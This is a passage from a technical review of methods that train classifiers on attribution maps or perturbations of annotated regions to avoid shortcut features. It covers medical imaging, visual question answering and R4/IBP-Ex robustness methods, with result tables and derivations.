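The last three rows measure faithfulness. The insertion score is the average probability of the class as a program restores pixels to an uninformative image, starting with those that have the highest attributions. The deletion score is the average probability as the program removes pixels in the same order. One score improved, one got worse and one stayed the same, so Akter and colleagues conclude that the better localisation doesn't indicate a general gain in faithfulness.

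The first two of these scores also depend on how the network handles damaged images. A network that stays confident when many pixels are missing gets a higher probability in both tests, whatever order the map ranks the pixels in. Here both averages rose by 0.05, and the difference between them stayed at 0.37. A network that had only become more confident on damaged images would produce the same pattern, so the scores are little evidence that the map's pixel ranking got better or worse.

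The distinction between localisation and faithfulness is especially relevant for this dataset because earlier work that Akter and colleagues cite found that the tumour type can be predicted from information outside the tumour, such as which part of the brain a slice shows. If a network uses this information, a map centred on the tumour would be misleading. For pituitary tumours, accuracy exceeded 94% with both kinds of training, although at most about 5% of the attribution fell inside the tumour. This is compatible with a network using the surrounding anatomy, but it could also reflect Grad-CAM's coarseness.

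The experiment used one dataset, one architecture, one attribution method and one random seed. The variation across five groups of patients was larger than the changes in the insertion and deletion scores. The team also trained for consistency but assessed it only by looking at examples.

### X-rays whose site or view predicts disease

Viviano and colleagues reported a similar mismatch several years earlier, with masks that training did use and with test data that reversed the shortcut. All their networks were ResNet-18s, and they repeated each experiment with ten random seeds. For every test image they selected as many high-attribution pixels as the mask contained and computed the overlap of the two sets, $|P \cap E| / |P \cup E|$. If the mask covers a share $q$ of the image, pixels chosen at random have an overlap of about

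$$\frac{q^2}{2q - q^2} = \frac{q}{2-q}$$

A random selection of pixels with the same area as the mask would have an intersection over union with it of about 0.05 if the mask covers a tenth of the image and 0.33 if it covers half, so overlaps are comparable only between methods tested with the same masks.

In their artificial task of telling one cross from two, overlap and accuracy rose together. An ordinary network followed the box in the corner and scored an AUROC of about 0 once the box's meaning was reversed, while the methods that moved attribution away from the box made the network generalise better. Even here, networks trained only on images with everything outside the mask scrambled were an exception. They learned to count crosses, but their maps still highlighted the box when it appeared in test images.

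For a more realistic test, the researchers combined chest X-rays from two hospital archives and trained models to detect an enlarged heart. One archive supplied 90% of the sick patients in training, and the other supplied 90% in testing. Masks marked the edges of the images, where the archives differ visibly. In another experiment, the condition was pneumonia and the shortcut was whether the X-ray beam passed through the body from front to back or back to front. There, the masks marked everything outside the boxes that radiologists had drawn around the signs of disease.

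Besides the gradient penalty and GradMask, they tested a method of their own called ActDiff. It makes a copy of each image, $x_{\text{masked}}$, in which the marked pixels are shuffled, and penalises the difference between the network's internal activations $o(x)$ for the two versions:

$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda\,\lVert o(x_{\text{masked}}) - o(x)\rVert_2$$

An adversarial method with the same goal trained a second network to tell the two sets of activations apart and the first network to prevent this. The table gives the results for the view experiment, where random guessing has an AUROC of 0.5.

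| Training | AUROC | Overlap, input gradient | Overlap, integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Shuffled images only | 0.56 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| ActDiff | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Adversarial | 0.62 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| GradMask | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.05 |

GradMask had the best overlap for input gradients, but its networks classified patients as sick or healthy no better than chance. ActDiff had the best AUROC, not far below the 0.76 that ordinary networks reached when the view was unrelated to disease. Its overlap was lower than that of ordinary training, so choosing between the two methods by their maps would have meant picking GradMask, the worse classifier.

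GradMask did change behaviour, however. An AUROC of 0.20 means that the ordinary networks usually ranked healthy patients as more likely to be sick than sick ones, as expected if they followed the view. The rise to 0.49 with GradMask suggests that the network relied much less on the view but didn't use the lungs enough to be useful. A score near 0.5 could also come from two cues that affect the ranking in opposite ways with about equal strength.

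The bottom row tells us little about strong gradient penalties, because the automatic search chose a strength of 0.0001, the smallest value allowed, and these networks in effect received ordinary training. In a supplementary test, the researchers fixed the strength at 1 and used validation data with the same shortcut as the training data. The gradient penalty then scored 0.36 on the view task and 0.59 on the site task, compared with 0.37 and 0.64 for ordinary training. These settings were not tuned, but the results give no sign that a larger strength would have made the method work.

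In the site experiment, the relation was looser than in the artificial task but less contradictory than in the view experiment.

| Training | AUROC | Overlap, input gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Shuffled images only | 0.77 | 0.38 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.57 | 0.38 |

ActDiff and GradMask improved both AUROC and overlap, but their AUROC gains were no larger than the standard deviation of the ordinary networks (0.05). Training on shuffled images gave the highest average AUROC but did not improve overlap. When neither archive was associated with disease, GradMask still raised overlap from 0.48 to 0.55, while AUROC hardly changed (0.93 and 0.94). A penalty can therefore improve a network's attribution map even when the network has no such shortcut to unlearn.

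Viviano and colleagues' explanation concerns the masks more than the maps. A mask can separate the core features from the shortcut only if they occupy different places. The beam's direction affects how the whole chest looks, including the lungs inside the boxes, so a network could rely only on the area inside the boxes and still recognise the view. Filters that a convolutional network learns inside the mask can also produce attribution outside it, even if the network has not learned the shortcut. This is similar to the feature leakage that Shah and colleagues described.

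They caution that their samples were small, with about 2,700 to 5,500 training images in the X-ray tasks, that the shifts between training and testing were very large, and that they tested only medical imaging. They ask for tests in other settings before anyone concludes that good maps and good generalisation are unrelated. The methods also depended on validation data in which the shortcut was reversed. With validation data that resembled the training data, ActDiff scored 0.33 on the view task, slightly below ordinary training.

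*Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (2024) reports similar evidence from text classifiers trained to assign high attributions to the words that people consider relevant. Classifiers whose attributions matched those words more closely were not reliably more accurate on texts from other sources. Most of the penalised models did not come to rely on the relevant words, and when the researchers forced them to rely on those words more, accuracy on the unfamiliar texts fell. This drop is harder to explain by poor attribution maps. It suggests that the words people mark may not be enough to classify the text, or that concentrating on them makes the model neglect other useful evidence.

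### Training on wrong annotations

Even when accuracy and plausibility both rise, the annotations may not have caused the gain in accuracy. An extra loss term makes the training data harder to fit, and almost anything that does so can reduce reliance on an easy shortcut. Weight decay works in this way. To isolate the contribution of the annotations, researchers repeat the training with random ones and split the gain into two parts:

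$$a_{\text{human}} - a_0 = (a_{\text{random}} - a_0) + (a_{\text{human}} - a_{\text{random}})$$

Here $a_0$ is the accuracy after ordinary training, and $a_{\text{human}}$ and $a_{\text{random}}$ are the accuracies after training with human and random annotations. The first bracket is the effect of adding any extra loss term, and the second is the effect of the information in the annotations.

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, applied this control to visual question answering, in which a model answers a question about a photograph. The shortcut is the wording of the question. For example, a model can learn that the answer to a certain type of question is usually "no" and answer without using the picture. The benchmark VQA-CPv2 exposes this shortcut because the distribution of answers differs between its training and test questions.

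Two methods, HINT and SCR, were supposed to make models base their answers on the picture. Both measure how sensitive an answer is to each region by summing the gradients of the answer's probability with respect to the numbers that represent the region. HINT penalises a model if ranking the regions by sensitivity gives a different order from a human ranking. SCR penalises it if an unimportant region affects the correct answer more than an important one does, or if the most influential region favours a wrong answer. HINT raised test accuracy from 40.1% to 48.2%, and SCR raised it to 49.1%.

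Shrestha and colleagues then reversed the human scores, so that the methods directed the model to irrelevant regions. In another version, they replaced the scores with random numbers.

| Annotations | HINT, test accuracy | SCR, test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Reversed | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random, fixed | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| Random, redrawn in every pass through the data | 48.1% | 49.2% |

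By the formula above, human annotations contributed 0.1 points of HINT's 8.1-point gain and none of SCR's 9.0-point gain. None of the differences between versions of the same method was statistically significant.

The gains seem to come from weakening what the model had learned about the questions. Accuracy on the training set fell from 84.0% to 73.9% with HINT and 75.9% with SCR. HINT raised test accuracy from 41.1% to 65.2% on yes/no questions, where "no" is the more common answer in training and "yes" in testing. On questions about numbers, which often require locating and counting objects, test accuracy rose only from 12.0% to 13.8%. To test this explanation, the researchers dropped the annotations and added a term that always pushes the scores of all answers towards zero, even correct ones. With this term applied to just 1% of the training data, test accuracy was 48.9%.

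This is strong evidence about why accuracy rose on this benchmark, but weaker evidence about what better maps could achieve, because the maps had barely improved. The rank correlation between HINT's sensitivities and human attention was 0.10, up from 0.01 with ordinary training. For 70% of its correct answers, the region the model was most sensitive to was not among the three that people considered most relevant.

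The human annotations also seem to have had a small effect, which the larger change in yes/no answers concealed on VQA-CPv2. Two HINT models with different random annotations were both right or both wrong on 96.9% of questions, but a model with human annotations matched either of them on only about 91%. On VQAv2, where training and test answers have similar distributions, HINT reduced accuracy by 3.1 points with human annotations and by 4.9 with fixed random ones.

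Faulty annotations are another possible reason for weak effects. *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (2024) argues that researchers have trained and tested these methods on many questions whose relevant objects are missing from the model's representation of the image. In GQA, another dataset of questions about photographs, the usual procedure marks any detected object that overlaps the right location as relevant. It marks an average of 5.4 objects per question, but only 2.6 of them are the right kind of object. If about half of the marked objects are irrelevant, human annotations differ less from random ones than expected.

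A control map can also contain useful information. *Training Better Deep Learning Models Using Human Saliency* (2024) reports that CYBORG, a training method that uses maps of where people look, detected synthetic faces better when a generic bell-shaped blob replaced the human maps. This undermines the claim that the details of the human maps matter for that task. But a face usually fills the middle of its photograph, so a central blob probably carries much of the same information. Random noise, which the researchers also tried, is a cleaner way to check whether an extra loss term helps regardless of which part of the image it emphasises.

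### The reply from VisFIS

In *VisFIS* (2022), Ying, Hase and Bansal accept Shrestha and colleagues' result for the earlier methods but argue that human annotations can help if training uses them differently. VisFIS combines the same four objectives that Dembinsky and colleagues later separated. Ying and colleagues tested it on three question-answering datasets: GQA; CLEVR-XAI, which has computer-generated scenes and exact masks; and VQA-HAT, whose annotations record which parts of a blurred photograph people chose to sharpen. They created a shift between two parts of the data by placing 80% of the questions that begin with the same few words in one part and 20% in the other.

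The table compares the two controls, using accuracy on the shifted test data.

| Method and dataset | Ordinary | Human annotations | Random annotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| HINT, VQA-CPv2 | 40.1% | 48.2% | 48.1% |
| VisFIS, CLEVR-XAI | 36.8% | 43.8% | 33.3% |
| VisFIS, GQA | 31.8% | 34.9% | 29.9% |
| VisFIS, VQA-HAT | 28.8% | 31.2% | 27.5% |

With random annotations, VisFIS did worse than ordinary training on all three datasets, so its gains can't come from the extra loss terms alone. VisFIS also raised accuracy on test questions without the shift, by 1.5 points on CLEVR-XAI, whereas HINT and SCR had lowered accuracy on VQAv2. *VisFIS* reports gains of 2.4 to 3.4 points on three other random splits of CLEVR-XAI.

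The gap between the last two columns overstates the value of the annotations, because random annotations actively harm VisFIS, probably by training the model to be unsure about pictures that still show the relevant object. A fairer comparison is a model that learns to answer from random subsets of the regions and uses no annotations. It reached 39.1% on CLEVR-XAI, 4.7 points below VisFIS. With LXMERT, a stronger pretrained model, the gain over ordinary training was 1.1 points.

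In most of these tests, the earlier methods did not significantly beat the best model without annotations, which supports Shrestha and colleagues. Ying and colleagues also tested each objective separately on CLEVR-XAI. They measured plausibility as the rank correlation between the model's attributions and the human annotations, multiplied by 100.

| Training | Accuracy, shifted data | Plausibility |
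|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.8% | 28.8 |
| Invariance | 38.9% | 28.6 |
| Alignment | 41.6% | 37.2 |
| Sufficiency, human annotations | 40.9% | 16.3 |
| Sufficiency, random subsets | 39.1% | 17.3 |
| Uncertainty | 38.3% | 8.6 |
| All four (VisFIS) | 43.8% | 22.7 |

Invariance, the objective closest to a gradient penalty, gained about as much as training on random subsets, which needs no annotations. Alignment did better than Sufficiency, contrary to what Dembinsky and colleagues found in their images. The two experiments differ in many ways. The inputs in VisFIS are boxes around whole detected objects, so each attribution refers to an object instead of a pixel. The shift in VisFIS also affects the answers to types of question instead of a visible shortcut. Neither team tested which difference matters.

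VisFIS, in the bottom row, had the highest accuracy but less plausible maps than ordinary training, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that supervision works by making explanations plausible. Across all the CLEVR-XAI models, the correlation between average plausibility and accuracy was only 0.14 (±0.19). Ying and colleagues argue that plausibility matters only if the explanation is also faithful. They sorted 4 million individual predictions by how well the attribution identified the regions that the prediction depended on. Among the most faithful explanations, the model was right about 90% of the time when the map fully agreed with the human annotation and about 12.5% when it disagreed completely. Among the least faithful explanations, agreement made almost no difference to accuracy.

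This pattern makes sense because when a faithful map misses the relevant object, the model did ignore it. But the comparison is between questions, not training methods, and the researchers acknowledge that the trends may not be causal. Questions about large, obvious objects, for example, could produce both correct answers and agreement with people. The finding is also useful only to those who can tell which maps are faithful, which requires removing regions and measuring the effect on the prediction.

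Ying and colleagues then tested whether such measurements, taken on ordinary test data, predict a model's accuracy on shifted data. Accuracy on ordinary data alone had a correlation of 0.86 with accuracy on shifted data. Adding measures of how the model behaved when relevant or irrelevant regions were missing gave 0.85, which was no improvement. This may be because the shift was in the questions, whereas these measures tested reliance on parts of the picture. A model can ignore every irrelevant object and still answer "no" because of how the question begins.

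## Training against changes in the marked features

Instead of penalising an attribution, researchers can change the marked features during training and penalise the network if its answer gets worse. Heo and colleagues write the ideal version as

$$L = \ell\big(f(x), y\big) + \alpha \max_{|\epsilon_i| \le \kappa} \ell\big(f(x + A \odot \epsilon),\, y\big)$$

Here $\ell$ is the classification loss, $y$ the label, $A$ the mask, $\epsilon$ a change to the input and $\kappa$ the largest change allowed in any pixel. The second term, weighted by $\alpha$, is the highest loss that any allowed change can cause. Calculating this exactly takes far too long for most networks, so practical methods sample random changes, search for ones that raise the loss, or calculate an upper limit on the loss.

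### Random replacement

The simplest method replaces the maximum with an average over $J$ random draws:

$$L_{\text{random}} = \ell\big(f(x), y\big) + \frac{\alpha}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} \ell\big(f(x + A \odot \epsilon_j),\, y\big), \qquad \epsilon_j \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

Heo and colleagues call this Avg-Ex. Each draw costs one more ordinary training pass, with no second derivatives.

Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022), in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, tried a version of this training on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, adding noise everywhere outside the core regions. The networks overfitted to the noise and became less accurate on clean images, so Singla and colleagues left the noise out of about half of the training batches. The table shows the accuracy of the resulting networks.

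| Training | Clean images | Noise outside the core region |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.4% | 52.0% |
| Random noise | 73.7% | 59.2% |
| Gradient penalty | 75.1% | 54.4% |
| Both | 75.0% | 63.9% |

The test used the same kind of noise in the same regions as the training, so part of the gain may come from familiarity with noise.

Other replacements can work too. *Counterexamples*, which are extra training copies with the marked region altered, scored within 1.7 points of the gradient penalty on every measure in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (2022). When the sufficiency objective that Dembinsky and colleagues tested improved results under random shortcuts, accuracy on test data that kept the shortcut often stayed the same or fell, as one would expect if the network had stopped using it.

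### Why independent noise fails on large regions

Proposition 1 of Heo and colleagues describes a weakness of pixel-by-pixel noise. Suppose that a linear model predicts a number $y$ from $D$ marked features, each exactly equal to $y$, and one core feature, which equals $y$ plus noise of variance $1/K$. Training adds independent noise of variance 1 to every marked feature. The fitted weights are

$$w_{\text{marked}} = \frac{1}{D+K} \text{ each}, \qquad w_{\text{core}} = \frac{K}{D+K}$$

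This is the usual rule for combining noisy measurements, which weights each one by the inverse of its noise variance. With $K = 10$ and one marked feature, the core feature gets a weight of 0.91. With $D = 100$ marked features, it gets 0.09 and the marked features together get 0.91. Each copy of the shortcut is noisy, but the model averages 100 copies, so most of the noise cancels.

Heo and colleagues present this as a drawback of perturbation training in general and recommend adding a gradient penalty. The linear example supports a narrower conclusion. With squared loss, the average loss under noise of variance $\sigma^2$ is

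$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x + A\odot\epsilon) - y)^2\big] = (f(x) - y)^2 + \sigma^2 \sum_{d=1}^{D} w_d^2$$

The last term is a gradient penalty, so in a linear model the two methods share the weakness. Training against worst-case changes avoids it. If each marked feature can change by up to $\kappa$, the worst change moves the output by $\kappa\sum_d |w_d|$, which is $0.91\kappa$ for $D = 100$, whereas independent noise of variance 1 typically moves it by only $\sqrt{100}/110 \approx 0.09$. Replacing one solid colour with another also shifts all the marked pixels together, so training on such replacements should discourage reliance on the colour much more than training on pixel noise does.

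### Searching for the worst change

PGD-Ex, named after projected gradient descent, searches step by step for a harmful change to the marked pixels. At each step, it computes how the loss depends on those pixels, moves each one slightly in the direction that raises the loss, and cuts back any change larger than $\kappa$. The network then trains on the altered image. Heo and colleagues used seven steps and saw little benefit from more. The search can stop at a change that is only locally the worst, so a network that withstands it may still fail on other changes.

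Restricting the search to the mask leaves the network free to respond to the core features. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, instead trained networks against worst-case changes to all pixels. Accuracy on unaltered images fell from 90.9% to 80.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 96.3% to 70.8% on ImageNette, a small subset of ImageNet.

### Interval bounds

IBP-Ex uses *interval bound propagation* to calculate limits on the output for all allowed changes at once. Each marked pixel starts as the interval from $x_i - \kappa$ to $x_i + \kappa$, and each unmarked pixel stays a single number. A linear layer with weights $W$ and biases $b$ converts intervals with centres $c$ and half-widths $h$ into intervals with

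$$c' = Wc + b, \qquad h' = |W|\,h$$

where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU unit simply applies to both ends of its interval. The last layer yields a lower and an upper limit for each logit. Training then computes the loss from the lower limit of the true class and the upper limits of all the others. If the true class still has the largest value, no allowed change can alter the decision.

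The limits are valid but can be loose. Suppose two hidden units both equal $x$, which lies between 0 and 1, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The true result is always 0, but interval arithmetic treats the units as independent and returns the range from −1 to 1. These errors accumulate across layers, and Heo and colleagues recommend IBP-Ex only for networks with fewer than four layers.

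In their timings on the skin lesions, IBP-Ex was about as fast as the gradient penalty.

| Training | Time relative to ordinary training |
|---|---|
| Gradient penalty | 2.3 |
| IBP-Ex | 2.2 |
| PGD-Ex | 4.9 |
| IBP-Ex and gradient penalty | 3.5 |
| PGD-Ex and gradient penalty | 7.0 |

### Gradient penalties over a region

Ghitu and colleagues keep the gradient as the training target but penalise its largest value anywhere within a distance $\rho$ of the example:

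$$L_{R4} = \ell\big(f(x), y\big) + \lambda \max_{\lVert \xi \rVert \le \rho} \big\lVert A \odot \nabla f(x + A \odot \xi) \big\rVert$$

They call this R4, for "robustly right for the right reasons". If $\rho = 0$, R4 reduces to a gradient penalty without the square. They approximate the maximum in three ways.

| Variant | Method | Cost | Estimate of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rand-R4 | Tries random changes and keeps the worst | One gradient per change | Too low |
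| Adv-R4 | Searches for the worst change in steps | Derivatives of the gradient at every step | Too low |
| Cert-R4 | Carries intervals forward and backward through the network | At most four times an ordinary pass | Too high |

The method's formulas for images measure how much the gradient changes from its value at the example, not how large it is. For $f(s) = s$ the gradient is constant, so a penalty on the change alone would be zero even though the output depends entirely on the shortcut. The method therefore also needs the ordinary penalty on the gradient at the example. If the gradient with respect to the marked features has length at most $d_0$ at the example and differs from that value by at most $\delta$ throughout the region, its length is at most $d_0 + \delta$ anywhere in the region.

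Making the whole function smoother can limit such departures with less computation. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) report that explicit curvature penalties and adversarial training make training about four times slower. They instead use a larger learning rate, which favours smoother functions and adds almost no computation. Like weight decay, however, a larger learning rate doesn't distinguish the shortcut from the core features.

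### What a small gradient along the path guarantees

A limit on the gradient over a region gives a limit on the effect of a finite change. Let $v$ be a change to the marked features only, with length $r = \lVert v \rVert$, and let $g_S$ be the gradient with respect to those features. If the length of $g_S$ is at most $d$ everywhere on the straight line from $x$ to $x + v$, then

$$\lvert f(x+v) - f(x)\rvert = \left\lvert \int_0^1 g_S(x + tv)\cdot v\, dt \right\rvert \le \int_0^1 \lVert g_S(x+tv)\rVert\, \lVert v\rVert\, dt \le d\,r$$

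The first step adds up the slopes along the line, and the second uses the fact that a dot product cannot exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths. For example, changing 16 pixels by 0.5 each is a change of length 2, so with $d = 0.1$ it can move the output by at most 0.2. As with the ordinary gradient penalty, a larger marked region needs a stricter limit.

Ghitu and colleagues derive a similar limit, $d\rho(1 + \rho/2)$, by expanding the function to second order. They incorrectly state that a limit on the gradient also limits the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. For example, the slope of $0.0001\sin(1000x)$ never exceeds 0.1, but its second derivative reaches 100. Their inequality still holds because $dr$ is smaller than their limit whenever $r \le \rho$. The path argument doesn't use second derivatives, so it also applies to ReLU networks, whose gradients jump at the kinks.

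They also argue that combining IBP-Ex with a gradient penalty overlooks higher-order terms. This criticism seems mistaken, because valid interval bounds on the output cover every change within the box, however nonlinear the function is. If R4 works better, there must be another reason, perhaps how easily training can reduce each method's penalty.

A small gradient is sufficient for a stable output but not necessary. Bhusal and colleagues found that adversarial training made predictions more robust, but the gradient maps changed more, relative to the change in output, than after ordinary training.

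### How far the region must reach

The guarantee is only useful if the region contains the change that matters in practice. For the cubic model $G(s) = (3s - s^3)/2$, the ordinary gradient penalty is zero at $s = 1$ and $s = -1$. A penalty with a radius of 0.2 would cover slopes of up to 0.54 around $s = 1$ within the data's range, since $G'(0.8) = \tfrac32(1 - 0.64) = 0.54$. But the flattened function built earlier from two ReLU units, which is constant beyond $s = \pm\tfrac12$ and has a slope of 2 in the middle, has zero gradient throughout both regions and still flips between −1 and 1. To do the same with a radius of 0.9, a function of this kind would need a slope of 10. At a radius of 1 the two regions meet at $s = 0$, so the function can no longer flip while keeping zero gradient in both. If the training data contains only the version with the patch, the radius must be 2 to reach the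 version without it.

PGD-Ex and IBP-Ex need an equally wide region, because the flattened function also gives the right answer after any change of up to 0.2. Heo and colleagues express this requirement in a second theorem about Gaussian processes. Its bound on the change in output is proportional to the largest distance, measured along the shortcut, between any input and the nearest input on which robust training has achieved a low loss.

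The experiments on the half-image digits fit this account. The table gives worst-group accuracy for different values of $\kappa$, which is measured in the units of the network's input.

| Largest change per pixel | PGD-Ex | PGD-Ex and gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 15.4% | 40.1% |
| 0.1 | 13.6% | 30.0% |
| 1 | 40.1% | 91.3% |
| 2 | 52.8% | 92.0% |
| 3 | 51.4% | 95.8% |
| 4 | 58.6% | 95.4% |
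| 5 | 42.6% | 86.3% |

Small changes barely helped, and accuracy rose sharply between 0.1 and 1. The decline at 5 suggests that very large changes make training harder.

On the skin lesions, Heo and colleagues tested a realistic change by painting out the patches in benign images. Accuracy fell from 99.0% to 62.2% with PGD-Ex and from 98.5% to 81.6% with IBP-Ex, although the two methods had almost the same worst-group accuracy. They attribute the difference to IBP-Ex covering every change in the box, including large ones that PGD-Ex's search may miss. The standard deviations after painting were about 17 points, so the ranking is uncertain. Both methods still seem to have left the networks relying substantially on the patch. The 62.2% for PGD-Ex is close to the 65.4% that the same networks scored on benign images that never had a patch.

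### Results on the benchmarks

The first comparison comes from Heo and colleagues and gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

| Training | Decoy digits, half image | Plant leaves | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty | 46.2 | 68.2 | 60.2 |
| Random noise (Avg-Ex) | 19.5 | 64.5 | 55.2 |
| PGD-Ex | 51.4 | 78.5 | 64.4 |
| IBP-Ex | 47.6 | 73.8 | 64.2 |
| PGD-Ex and gradient penalty | 95.8 | 76.7 | 67.5 |
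| IBP-Ex and gradient penalty | 95.0 | 80.1 | 65.2 |

On the digits, neither PGD-Ex nor the gradient penalty did well alone, but together they reached 95.8%. When the gradient penalty's strength was reduced from 1 to 0.0001, the combination reached only 57.2%. Penalizing other attributions helped less. A penalty on integrated gradients, which would detect the failure in $G(s)$, reached 17.6% alone and 62.1% with PGD-Ex.

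Training with random noise was no better than ordinary training on the skin lesions (55.2% against 55.9%). On the plant leaves, adding the gradient penalty to PGD-Ex slightly lowered accuracy. In a small transformer trained on the half-image digits, a penalty on attention maps left worst-group accuracy at 8.1%, the same as ordinary training. PGD-Ex alone reached 37.4%, and adding the attention penalty raised this only to 39.4%.

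The second comparison comes from Ghitu and colleagues. The smoothed penalty uses SmoothGrad instead of the plain gradient.

| Training | Decoy digits, corner | Decoy DERM | Decoy IMDB | Skin lesions | Plant leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty | 85.4 | 68.3 | 64.7 | 63.0 | 64.8 |
| Smoothed penalty | 85.3 | 70.8 | 68.6 | 64.6 | 61.9 |
| IBP-Ex | 83.7 | 67.5 | – | 69.6 | 72.4 |
| IBP-Ex and gradient penalty | 88.1 | 70.1 | – | 70.9 | 76.0 |
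| Rand-R4 | 88.9 | 69.5 | 74.0 | 78.2 | 66.5 |
| Adv-R4 | 89.5 | 70.5 | 83.0 | 66.7 | 79.2 |
| Cert-R4 | 94.7 | 78.1 | – | 71.5 | 82.3 |

Cert-R4 raised accuracy on the corner-square digits from 85.4% to 94.7% and led on three of the four datasets where the researchers tested it. The variants that need less computation were less dependable. Rand-R4 did best on the skin lesions, but on the plant leaves its worst-group accuracy varied by 29 points between runs and its average accuracy was lower than with ordinary training. Adv-R4 did worse on the skin lesions than IBP-Ex combined with the gradient penalty. IBP-Ex alone was slightly worse than the gradient penalty on both datasets with corner squares.

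On film reviews, R4 replaces suspect words with other suspect words and penalises the gradient at each replacement. Rand-R4 chooses the words at random, while Adv-R4 goes through the positions in turn and picks the word with the largest gradient for each. These replacements cover realistic changes, such as swapping one name for another, but not the path between the words' embeddings, so the guarantee $dr$ doesn't apply. The improvement from 64.7% to 83.0% is still large, but Adv-R4 varied by 12 points between runs.

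The newer methods also do better in ablation tests with noise. On Salient ImageNet, noise in the irrelevant regions reduced the accuracy of PGD-Ex combined with the gradient penalty by only 0.8 points, compared with 6.1 for the gradient penalty alone. Adv-R4 raised relative core sensitivity from 51.6 to 68.5, with the same plain accuracy as ordinary training. On the plant leaves with strong background noise, the combination had an average accuracy of 67.5%, compared with 56.1% for the gradient penalty, but its worst-group accuracy still fell to 50.8%.

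The skin-lesion gains call for the same caution as those of the gradient penalty. In Heo and colleagues' experiments, accuracy on malignant lesions fell from 79.6% with ordinary training to between 67.7% and 71.7% with PGD-Ex, IBP-Ex and their combinations. Averaging this accuracy with the accuracy on benign images without a patch gives 67.8% to 70.0% for these methods, against 67.8% for ordinary training. Most of the improvement in the worst group could therefore come from answering "benign" more often.

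The gradients measured by Ghitu and colleagues are also inconclusive there. On Decoy DERM, compared with the gradient penalty, Cert-R4 cut the range of the marked gradients from 5,800 to 1.3 and the ratio of marked to unmarked ranges from 0.99 to 0.003. On the skin lesions, the ratio was 0.84 with both methods. Cert-R4 trains on the same kind of interval limits that this measure uses, so a low value is weaker evidence than accuracy on inputs with the shortcut changed.

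### Large networks and imperfect masks

The Cert-R4 results come from small networks. The one for the corner-square digits had a single hidden layer, and accuracy dropped quickly when Ghitu and colleagues changed the number of layers without retuning. The gradient limits stayed close to zero, so these networks were still insensitive to the marked pixels, but that doesn't make them good classifiers, since a network that gives every image the same answer is insensitive too. The researchers report no Cert-R4 results for the two large pretrained networks, ResNet-18 and BERT. *Position* (2025), a paper on certified robustness, reports that interval methods in general worked with few types of architecture until very recently, and that they need too much time and memory for complex networks or high-dimensional data.

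Missing masks were less of a problem. On the corner-square digits, Cert-R4's accuracy hardly changed as masks became scarcer and collapsed only when none were left. Cert-R4 used no weight decay on that dataset, so its robustness must come from the masks. Rand-R4 and Adv-R4 also tolerated missing masks better than IBP-Ex or the gradient penalty. On Decoy DERM, accuracy depended more on the share of masks available.

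Wrong masks did more damage. Enlarged masks did the most, because they also suppress core features. Displaced masks hurt most on Decoy DERM, where the squares are larger. Shrinking the masks had little effect, which is surprising because the uncovered edge of a square still contains the shortcut, and none of these objectives penalises unmarked copies of it.

The skin-lesion archive has no masks for malignant images, so training never alters them, and better optimisation cannot make up for this. A guarantee that holds around the benign images does not extend to a malignant lesion with a patch beside it. To cover that case, researchers would have to mark the skin where a patch could appear, or paste patches into malignant training images.

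## Whether attributions should be a training target

The argument against training on attributions has four steps:

1. An attribution summarises a model by one rule, applied at chosen inputs.
2. Models with equal training loss can have different attributions.
3. Training keeps any change that lowers the loss, whether or not it removes the shortcut.
4. A clean map, with little attribution on the marked features, is therefore weaker evidence that a model ignores them if training rewarded clean maps.

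Researchers who accept much of this still draw different conclusions. Sarpong and Commey favour explanation penalties in medicine when experts can name invalid reasons for a diagnosis. They add that steering a model away from a known confounder helps validate the attribution but doesn't replace tests of faithfulness. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (*Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition*, 2026) consider attributions a valid training signal only if they faithfully reflect the evidence behind a prediction. Lobet and Chiaromonte (*Aligned explanations in neural networks*, 2026) would redesign the network so that the attribution produces the prediction. Chen, Sun and colleagues (*Where Not to Learn*, 2026) train on attributions and report better accuracy, but warn that overlap between an attribution map and a mask doesn't prove causal reliance.

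### Faithfulness depends on the change considered

Sarpong and Commey argue that no attribution method is free of assumptions, because each has to define an absent feature, a comparison point or a set of changes. One measure of faithfulness, infidelity, makes the dependence explicit. It compares the change in output that the scores $\phi$ predict with the change that occurs when someone subtracts a random perturbation $I$ from the input:

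$$\mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(I^{\top}\phi - (f(x) - f(x - I))\big)^2\Big]$$

With one feature and one size of perturbation, the best possible score is $(f(x) - f(x-I))/I$. For the cubic model $G(s) = (3s - s^3)/2$ at $s = 1$, the input gradient is 0, and the score is 0.145 for a perturbation of 0.1, 0.625 for 0.5, and 1 for a perturbation of 2, which removes the patch. All four values are correct, but only the score for a perturbation of 2 measures the effect of removing the patch.

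Jiao and colleagues try to avoid the weakness of gradients with LIMA, an attribution method that uses search instead. It divides an image into regions and selects them one at a time, favouring regions that preserve the prediction when shown alone and weaken it when removed. They then flip, rotate or otherwise transform the image and train the network so that LIMA selects the corresponding regions first, in the same order. On the ViT-B transformer, the insertion score rose from 0.45 to 0.68 and the deletion score fell from 0.14 to 0.05, both improvements.

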